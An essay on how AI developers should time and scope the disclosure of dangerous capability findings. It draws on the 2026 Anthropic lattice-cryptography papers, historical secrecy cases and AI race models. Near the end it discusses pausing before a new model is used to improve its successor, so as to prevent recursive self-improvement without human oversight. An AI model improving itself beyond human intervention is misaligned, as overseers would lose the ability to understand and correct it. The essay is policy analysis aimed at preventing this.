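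On 16 November, Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). Several of the cryptographers belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Its 21 members come from universities, research institutions and industry, and serve in a personal capacity.

More detail about the review comes from Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, but only at third hand. Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises the cryptocurrency site Unchained's report of his remarks. By this account, about 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then sent out roughly 26 results. It planned to publish on Wednesday 25 November, but moved the date to Friday because of Thanksgiving, and then to Monday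 30 November. Drake blamed the rumours on accidental leaks, saying that too many people knew and that they used ordinary tools such as Slack instead of encrypted messages.

The rumours began on 25 November, the day Anthropic had first planned to publish. That day Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was virtually certain the AI companies were sitting on cryptographic "bombshells", according to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also predicted that some of the new algorithms would break systems already in use. On 28 November The Guardian described rumours of significant findings at the leading laboratories. By then people online were discussing a fast method of factoring large numbers, which would break RSA, one of the most widely used kinds of encryption. *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026)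 quotes one post that predicted "apocalyptic" results.

The review group accidentally made the speculation worse. On Sunday its new website listed a statement marked "Forthcoming". Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, had announced the group on social media, and then had to explain that it was independent of the company and that his post was not a hint. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that day that Anthropic had not answered questions about the group or the rumours. Readers who saw a new emergency panel, an unpublished statement and a silent company could easily conclude that something terrible had happened.

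The title of the main paper came out the next morning. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on the paper, had posted a hash of its title so he could prove later that he knew it. Anyone can hash a guess and compare the result, and Michael DeBono used two AI models to help him try plausible titles until one matched. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) explained the result hours before Anthropic published it. Hoskinson could have prevented people from checking their guesses by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws is much safer, because its hashes come from full descriptions that nobody could guess word for word.

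At about six that evening, Anthropic published four papers and the review group issued its assessment. The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of operations it needs grows much more slowly than for earlier attacks as the grids get larger. But the advantage appears only for grids far larger than anyone uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need vastly less computation but are still far beyond what any computer can do. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and its other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, an alternative with less regular grids.

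The group still expected the attack to improve soon. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could manage, and combine methods based on different mathematics. It also mentioned separate attacks on related problems, involving structured lattices, that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Those attacks appeared within about five weeks of the refutation's publication on 26 October.

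Aaronson asked why Anthropic hadn't released the papers once the rumours started, since they posed no immediate threat. One possible answer is that the outside estimate of how many operations the attack needed wasn't ready, and without it a paper about breaking new encryption standards could have caused its own panic. Drake recalled that Anthropic's own estimate fell from about 2¹⁰,⁰⁰⁰ operations to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ before publication, so the numbers were still changing. Two weeks for outside review was reasonable. But Anthropic could have said on Saturday that it had a theoretical result about lattices and no method of factoring, if that was true, and that the papers would follow on Monday.

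Anthropic may also have stayed silent because a broad assurance on Saturday that it knew of no danger to existing encryption might have looked misleading by Wednesday. That day, 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and urged operators of national security systems to change to the new standards immediately. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported the advice that evening. Mowshowitz attributes the warning to unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic that were separate from the lattice papers, and Britain's cybersecurity agency also said that the warning and the papers were distinct. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) traced the warning partly to the lattice papers, which is hard to believe because those papers weaken confidence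 in the standards that the agencies were telling people to adopt.

The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it had assessed the lattice results and remained confident in its standards. That was three days after publication and one day after the NSA's warning. The government had received the drafts on 16 November, so NIST could probably have had the statement ready for the evening of the 30th, when people most needed to know whether the standards were still safe.

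The companies kept the other findings quiet for much longer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026; reposted on the forum LessWrong by interstice, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been discussing them with the government since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Apparently only a few companies and government agencies knew about these findings. The lattice drafts went to a much larger group that included academics, and rumours spread within nine days. The difference is what one would expect if leaks depend on how many people know, but two cases can't establish a rule, and some of the November rumours may have come from the older secret.

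### Planning for a leak

Leaks are common enough that a developer should expect one. News of both the radio signal BLC-1 and Claude Mythos got out early. The developer can make most of the necessary decisions before it tells the first outsider.

The developer should start by writing a holding statement, a few sentences that it can publish within an hour. For the lattice papers, the statement might have read (in our invented wording): "We have found a theoretical attack on some lattice problems. It is slower than known attacks on the systems people use today. Outside cryptographers are checking it, and we will publish the papers by 30 November." The outside reviewers should approve the statement in advance, because the developer's word alone won't calm many people. Each assurance should cover only the finding being announced, in case the developer is also keeping something worse private. If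 attackers could use the capability at once, the statement should give less detail about the method and more about how people can protect themselves.

On 4 December OpenAI's Mark Chen flatly denied a claim that somebody had proved P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. The denial was helpful, but if a company denies every false rumour, people will treat its next refusal to comment as confirmation. A holding statement reduces this problem because the company can publish it whether the rumours are accurate, exaggerated or partly wrong.

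The developer and those it tells should also agree on what ends the embargo early. A vague rumour should trigger the holding statement but not full publication. If a journalist has the substance of the finding, or a rival publishes the same result, the developer should announce that day or the next. Evidence of an attack should end the embargo immediately, at least for protective advice, even if the repairs aren't ready. One named person, with a deputy, needs the authority to make this decision, even on a public holiday. Over Thanksgiving weekend in 2026, the rumours grew for at least two days while Anthropic gave no public explanation.

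Most of the clues in November came from preparations that outsiders could see. A developer should therefore keep placeholder pages offline until the hour of publication, ask reviewers not to post hashes or hints, and use encrypted messages. It should also keep a list of everyone who knows and tell each of them only what they need to know. A reviewer of the lattice attack had to see the mathematics, but someone planning a software upgrade only had to know which standard might be affected. Secrecy about financially important news also gives insiders a chance to trade on it. Anthropic's shares rose nearly 16% on 30 November, and Novaknown's *Anthropic Didn't Crack Encryption. The NSA's 'Immediately' Rests on a Secret* (2026) notes that the rally came before the papers. The agreement with reviewers should forbid such trading.

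A permanent review group would remove another clue, because nobody could infer much from one more meeting of a group that met every month and regularly published routine statements. CIRG became news because it appeared in the middle of the rumours, and its website did not explain how it chose cases or published its findings. According to Drake, the organisers want to make CIRG permanent, ideally as an independent non-profit. It could then deliberately publish notices like Project Zero's, giving the general subject and the latest publication date. The word "Forthcoming" alarmed people partly because it gave neither a subject nor a date.

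The embargo also needs a final deadline that the developer can't keep moving. The period should begin when the developer first tells an outsider or when the result meets the trigger, whichever comes first. Otherwise a company could gain weeks by being slow to ask for help. A sensible starting point would be 30 days to announce that a capability exists and 90 to release the details, with a shorter limit if people could protect themselves without a patch. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a model to improve later ones, but that is a separate precaution and shouldn't extend these limits. Any extension should require written reasons and the agreement of an outside reviewer.

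The date should fall on an ordinary working day, when defenders have staff at work. If Drake's dates are right, each postponement of the lattice papers lasted only a few days, but together they moved publication from the first day of the rumours to the sixth. If a developer leaves the date open, somebody else may choose it. The companies with the older secret apparently had no agreed date, and VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than they expected.

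## Choosing what to leave out of the announcement

A developer must decide how much to publish as well as when. A software flaw is much less useful to attackers once people have installed the fix, but a recipe for a dangerous virus stays dangerous however long its publication is delayed. The developer therefore has to sort its findings into those everyone may read, those only some people should see, and those it should keep to itself.

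### What an announcement can give away

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The paper catalogues about 30 kinds. Suppose a developer announces that its model has broken into a hospital's network. The announcement could give away:

- That the feat is possible. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard, because a skilled reader may be able to work out the details.
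- How the model did it, including any attack code. Bostrom calls specific material like this a data hazard. Another example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- Which targets are weak. If the developer names the brand of firewall, attackers know which other hospitals to try.
- Where to direct attention. An attacker has countless options, and a warning about hospitals narrows the search even if every fact in it was already public. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard.

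The fact that the capability exists is the hardest thing to withhold. It fits in one sentence, and outside testers, officials and defenders can hardly help without knowing it, though most of them don't need to know the method. People may also infer it from a cancelled launch or a rush of repairs. Clumsy secrecy can make things worse, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

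### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might be possible. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard tried to keep this research out of print. Enrico Fermi, Columbia University's leading nuclear physicist, answered the suggestion with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

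On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing, and said he would cable if they agreed on anything. By mid-March the Columbia and Paris groups had each found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi reluctantly went along with the majority and delayed the Columbia papers. The Paris group had received no cable, so it published its findings.

Szilard's friends then proposed a fuller plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to record who made each discovery first, but the journals wouldn't print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British and American physicists agreed, but Joliot refused in early April. He and his group doubted that everyone would keep the agreement and feared losing credit and funding. They had also read a news release that wrongly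 suggested Americans had already published the same discovery.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the Paris group's estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. (The true figure is about 2.5.) Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and both countries started official research.

A second attempt worked much better. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor and asked the editor not to print it. That spring the Columbia group withheld its finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made carbon suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists later mismeasured the absorption, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. By the summer, the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before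 printing them. His committee soon controlled all American publication on the subject, without a government order.

Readers could still see that something was missing. TIME reported during the war that American scientists had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western papers on fission had stopped, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. The censorship had protected the method but suggested that the Americans thought a bomb was possible.

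Joliot's refusal is the part most relevant to AI developers. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or another leading scientist had written to them. Instead, they heard about it only from two refugees loosely attached to the Columbia group, after the French had already published once. Developers that want each other to show restraint would do better to agree on terms before any of them has a result, and to have senior people make the request.

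### Bird flu, 2011–12

In autumn 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but about 59% of known patients had died. On 20 December the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the conclusions without the methods (CIDRAP News, *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, 2011).

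The advice came from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts. Its chair, Paul Keim, expected the details to get out eventually but hoped to give vaccine and drug developers a head start. *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that the board also feared more laboratories would take up the work and one might accidentally release the virus. An AI developer that publishes a dangerous method faces the same problem, because readers can do as much damage through carelessness as through malice.

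The journals would agree to leave out details only if scientists with a legitimate need could still get them. No such arrangement existed, and participants at a WHO meeting in February 2012 concluded that one was impractical, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. The following month the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, after further corrections.

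NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised data did not describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States withheld useful information. The minority thought somebody could misuse Fouchier's results in the near term, and that health officials were too poorly equipped to benefit soon. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Nobody seems to have misused either paper, but few people had the skill to try, so this doesn't prove the majority right.

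The board may well have changed its mind mainly because of the new data. But its first plan had little chance without a way to share what the journals left out, and both the majority and the minority said one was critically needed. A developer planning to publish a shortened report should decide who will get the full version, and on what terms, before it cuts anything.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019 it announced the model, which could write fairly convincing text, but held back the full version because it worried about misuse. It first released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), then one with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the full model under a legal agreement.

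Outside researchers gave OpenAI some evidence for each decision. A group at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from the GPT-2 models out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, so releasing the full one seemed to add little risk. Another group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

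By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), attributes the talk of misuse it found online to the media attention around the launch. OpenAI created this attention hazard by explaining so publicly why it was holding the model back.

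MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the careful release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's Jack Clark said that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create them. The release is a limited example because the model turned out to be fairly harmless. Developers also can't stage the news that something is possible in the way they can stage a release by starting with a weaker model.

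### The most optimistic developer decides

Several groups could have released a full-sized GPT-2 in the first half of 2019, and none did. Two computer science graduates published their own version that August. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why such restraint tends to break down even when everyone means well. If any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits will act for all of them. Auctions have a similar problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

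Suppose that publishing a method would do more harm than good, and that N developers each judge this independently. If each has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the probability that at least one does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With five developers who are each wrong one time in ten, P is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. In practice, developers often read the same papers and consult the same experts, so their mistakes tend to coincide, which makes a lone mistaken publication less likely and a shared mistake more likely.

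The paper proposes several remedies. The developers could share their evidence and reasoning, although this may itself spread the dangerous information. Each could also consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour, and act only if the benefit looks large. In the paper's example, the true value and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. Each developer in a group of two should then act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each in a group of four only if its estimate is above 1.

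Otherwise, they could leave the decision to a law, an existing institution or a vote. If the five developers above follow a majority vote, a mistaken publication requires at least three of them to be wrong, and the chance of one falls from 41% to under 1%. Developers that can't talk to each other could imagine how the vote would go and act on the result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause work on combining DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

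Deference can also suppress warnings that people need. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this its main objection to deference, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour deference. They reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a wider vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg.

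The objection is stronger for AI than that reply suggests. If five companies that sell similar models vote on whether to warn the public, every voter profits from silence. The formula also applies to vetoes. If any of five reviewers can block a useful warning, and each wrongly objects one time in ten, 41% of useful warnings never appear. A sensible compromise is that developers seek others' agreement before publishing a dangerous method, but anyone can warn a government privately without permission.

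### Between silence and full publication

A developer can announce a result without the method. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while its predecessor had managed two in several hundred attempts. The post left most of the flaws that Mythos had found unnamed because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them.

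Even a vague description can help an attacker. The post described one flaw as being in a "memory-safe" program that keeps cloud customers' software apart. It didn't name the product, but probably only a handful fit that description. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard now lists a flaw in Firecracker, Amazon's program of this kind, and it may be the same flaw. The post would have been about as informative without mentioning the type of program.

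Developers can show evaluators material they withhold from the public, as Anthropic did when it sent HAWK's designers its attack before publishing it. Readers then have to trust the evaluators, who should at least publicly list what they saw and what the developer asked them to leave out.

A developer that withholds a report can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of it to prove later what it knew and when, as Anthropic does for software flaws. It should first add a long random string to the report, so that nobody can test guesses about the contents against the hash, and have an outside organisation record the hash and the time.

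Szilard's friends wanted journals to serve much the same purpose as a recorded hash. Tate (1940), the *Physical Review*'s receipt for his reactor paper, gives the paper's title and the date, 14 February. But the journal had to hold the secret manuscript, while someone who records a hash learns nothing about the content.

A commitment date is convincing only if an outsider has recorded it. Anthropic's ledger contained 7,349 hashes by 2 November 2026, but the company takes the commitment dates from its own records, and they can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. Outsiders can rely only on dates for which they have their own copy of the page. Ramanujan Machine (2026), a mathematics challenge, has a better arrangement because the organisers list a hash of each submission with the time to the second.

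A dishonest developer could also hash one report saying its model can do something and another saying it can't, then reveal whichever turned out to be true. To prevent this, developers should list every hash in one public ledger and explain why they haven't revealed the report behind any that stay sealed. Anthropic's ledger keeps withdrawn entries and marks them as such. Carlini and colleagues, whose post included hashes of unpublished documents, promised to publish those documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Some biological reports may never be safe to publish, but a developer could hash the results and the method separately and reveal only the results.

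### What withholding costs

Outsiders can't correct a claim they can't examine. In 2026 OpenAI announced on a press call that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, before any outsider had seen the proof. When the company published the proof, the claim was narrower than the announcement had suggested, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. OpenAI had handled a smaller claim better in February, when it posted its model's attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge and its chief scientist said six were probably correct. After experts had read the attempts, OpenAI (2026) put the number at at least five.

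Secrecy can also serve the company. Withholding a method as too dangerous to publish keeps it from competitors, and an alarming story about an unreleased model is good advertising. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, it said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Publishing that number probably wouldn't do harm. Attackers also wouldn't learn much from a model's rate of false alarms, one of the figures that Schneier and his co-author found missing from the Mythos announcement. They want a legal duty to publish overall performance figures like these. Until there is one, a developer could state what harm each omission prevents, or say that the reason is commercial.

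Withholding a method may hurt defenders most. The Columbia group's silence about carbon misled Germany, but it also kept the information from Britain. French physicists who had fled there were committed to deuterium, and the British followed them in thinking carbon an unlikely choice. During the bird flu dispute, the editor of *Science*, Bruce Alberts, warned that details of the mutant virus could be essential for developing treatments quickly. Developers that withhold a method should make a real effort to find the people who could use it for protection, including those in other countries.

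### What to publish, share and keep back

The NSABB's 2012 standard is a good starting point for AI. It favoured publishing everything unless somebody could directly misuse the information to create a significant danger in the near term, or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. Most mathematical proofs easily meet this standard. Even Anthropic's lattice papers were safe to publish in full, because the attack they described was far too slow to use.

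The hardest decision is whether to publish training methods. If a developer finds a way to train a dangerous model at a tenth of the usual cost, publishing the method would let many more people afford such a model, and no software patch could remove the danger. But the method is also the company's most valuable trade secret, which gives the company a commercial reason to withhold it, so an outside evaluator should confirm that the danger is real.

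The table applies the NSABB's standard to four kinds of finding. These are suggestions, and no company or government has adopted them.

| Finding | Publish | Share privately | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | The proof, any Lean version, the prompts, the cost and the number of failed attempts | Drafts, with experts who can check that the result is new | Normally nothing; if it breaks a cipher in use, treat it as a cyber capability |
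| A cyber capability | What the model can do, how often it fails, its false-alarm rate, and hashes of the withheld reports | Each flaw, with those who can repair it; the full test record, with government testers and an outside evaluator | Attack code and the names of weak targets, until people have had time to install repairs |
| A biological capability | That the model crossed a stated threshold, who checked this, and which safeguards are in place | Test results, with a few government laboratories; changes to screening, with companies that make DNA | Genetic sequences, laboratory instructions and the prompts that produced them, perhaps permanently |
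| A training method | The size of the improvement, and whether an outsider confirmed it | Enough detail for government testers to judge what others could build with it | The recipe and code, for as long as an outside evaluator agrees that they are dangerous |

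## What an announcement does to rival developers

Rival developers learn from an announcement that the capability is possible, even if the method is left out. Some will then work faster, and some may cut safety work to do so, which people in AI policy call racing. Keeping quiet doesn't reliably prevent this, because rivals may overestimate how far ahead a silent developer is.

### How news speeds rivals up

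An announcement helps rivals most by showing them which line of research is worth funding. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published charts showing that scores kept rising with more training and more time to think, but it hid the method and the model's full reasoning. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and explained how it had trained the model. Mark Chen of OpenAI said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. A laboratory that knows an approach works can stop funding the alternatives, though nobody can say how much longer DeepSeek would have needed without o1.

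News of a breakthrough also draws money and staff to rivals. The Soviet Union gave away no rocket designs when it launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, yet within a year the United States had created NASA and approved roughly a billion dollars for education, much of it in science and languages.

Rivals also start to see caution as a competitive disadvantage. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red". The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products, and to speed up the reviews that checked them for fairness. This is unusually direct evidence of the effect, because Google planned to change its safety process as well as its launch dates.

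Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies then took more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example induces rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards safety, and that this is a bad bargain if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

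### How secrecy can do the same

In the late 1950s American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. They could see little of the Soviet programme, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1961 satellite photographs led the analysts to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then the Kennedy administration had asked Congress for more missiles.

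The analysts had a boast they couldn't check, and an AI developer that hears rumours about a rival's unreleased model is in the same position. In November 2026, people who knew only that Anthropic had found something in cryptography guessed that it could break RSA. Managers at a rival developer could make a similar mistake and shorten their own tests to catch up with a lead that doesn't exist. Complete secrecy would avoid this, but a developer is more likely to end up with partial secrecy, as the leaks of 2026 showed.

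### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and if it isn't safe, it causes a disaster that affects everybody.

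A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it dislikes a rival's victory as much as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader will choose a safety level of Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams, or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and winning that way would be worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to cut. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would cut its safety and win. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader would choose complete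 safety.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses μ/(2e), again up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses c/(1 + e). The table shows averages over all possible capabilities for two races, each between two teams.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster if μ = 1 and e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if μ = 2 and e = 1 |
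|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 42% |

A developer has a fair idea of its own capability before anyone announces anything, so an announcement moves the teams from the second row of the table to the third. This lowers the danger from 56% to 42% in one race and raises it from 33% to 42% in the other. Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that more information means more danger, which is right if the teams start out knowing nothing.

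When μ = 1, even the strongest possible team cuts its safety to two-thirds because it can't tell how far ahead it is. An announcement lets a clear leader be more careful. When μ = 2, skill counts for more, so a strong team can be careful without knowing anything about its rival. An announcement then does harm when it reveals that the race is close.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied the same question in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In the earlier model, a team with any lead is certain to win. In theirs, a lead only raises the probability of winning, and they can vary how much a small lead raises it. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters more. When capabilities are public, rivals who discover that they are far apart race less hard, while rivals who discover that they are close cut safety further. The total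 risk can therefore be higher or lower than when each knows only its own capability.

Neither model is enough to settle whether a developer should announce a particular result, because both assume a single race with one big prize and a disaster that every team understands and wants to avoid. Real developers sell similar products side by side for years and disagree about the danger. Still, the models suggest that a developer should be especially careful about announcing a narrow lead, and that an exaggerated claim could be worse than an accurate one if it convinces a rival to hurry.

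### What rivals did in 2025 and 2026

When DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention in January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. But it had said in December that it was aiming for the end of January, so it doesn't seem to have moved this release up.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and other products. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Press reports said the company had brought the date forward, but Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the model had been in progress for months and that the code red was not why it came out that week. Google's success clearly changed what OpenAI's staff worked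 on, but it's much less clear whether it moved the release date by more than a few days.

Many other announcements came even closer together. Google announced its mathematics Olympiad result two days after OpenAI did. Anthropic and OpenAI released new coding models on the same day in February 2026 and published rival proofs of VP ≠ VNP that November. These short gaps show that the companies were nearly level and could publish finished work quickly, but not that any of them trained a model faster, because training a frontier model takes longer than two days.

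A better test would use a longer gap. Four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest cyber threshold, and Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. Two rivals were therefore withholding very capable models within six months. Mythos may have led them to spend more on cyber skills, or they may have been developing those skills anyway in training runs planned before April. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, but rivals evidently did not wait for its release before advancing their own models.

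The models' main prediction is that developers will cut safety to keep up with rivals, which outsiders can hardly observe. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, and that the pause was a real competitive setback. This is some evidence against the prediction, though outsiders have only the company's account of the setback.

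Calls for restraint haven't slowed everyone who makes them, either. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of other large AI companies joined the call within two days. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Most of that acceleration probably came before the September essay, so it doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. But Anthropic would have to halve its speed just to return to the previous year's pace.

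### A pause before building the successor

An AI developer could adapt SETI's no-reply rule by giving people time to examine a new system before using it to build its successor. Without that pause, a hidden flaw in the new system may carry over into the next one. The pause could also make an announcement less alarming to rivals, because they would know that the leader wasn't already using its new model to pull further ahead.

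On 30 November 2026 Amodei promised a short version of this. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a first small step. For a future law, the essay suggests starting with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. The purpose is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, which would go on without people intervening or understanding the work. Amodei wrote that AI couldn't yet do this but might be able to soon.

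The speed limit is one of five principles that Amodei wants in federal law. The others are risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators who work inside the companies, and a way to control the overall pace of development. Anthropic had already given such evaluators, including METR, access like an employee's.

Journalists gave conflicting accounts of what Anthropic had delayed. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a delayed release, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described delayed training. The essay covers several different delays:

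- Anthropic put off pre-training its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) gives the move as from November to January, with a further delay if the company isn't satisfied with its safety work by then.
- It had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse.
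- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The 14-day wait is separate from all three. It applies after training, and it restricts only one use of the model.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay and that more than 100 staff moved to safety work. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic's shares rose that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, particularly on the day of the lattice papers, but it suggests that executives may overestimate what caution costs them.

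### Are the waits long enough?

A wait delays a laboratory's research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model let them work 20% faster, for example, they would need about 11.7 days with it to do what takes 14 days with the old one. A 14-day wait would therefore set them back just over two days, a 60-day wait 10 days, and a 90-day wait 15 days.

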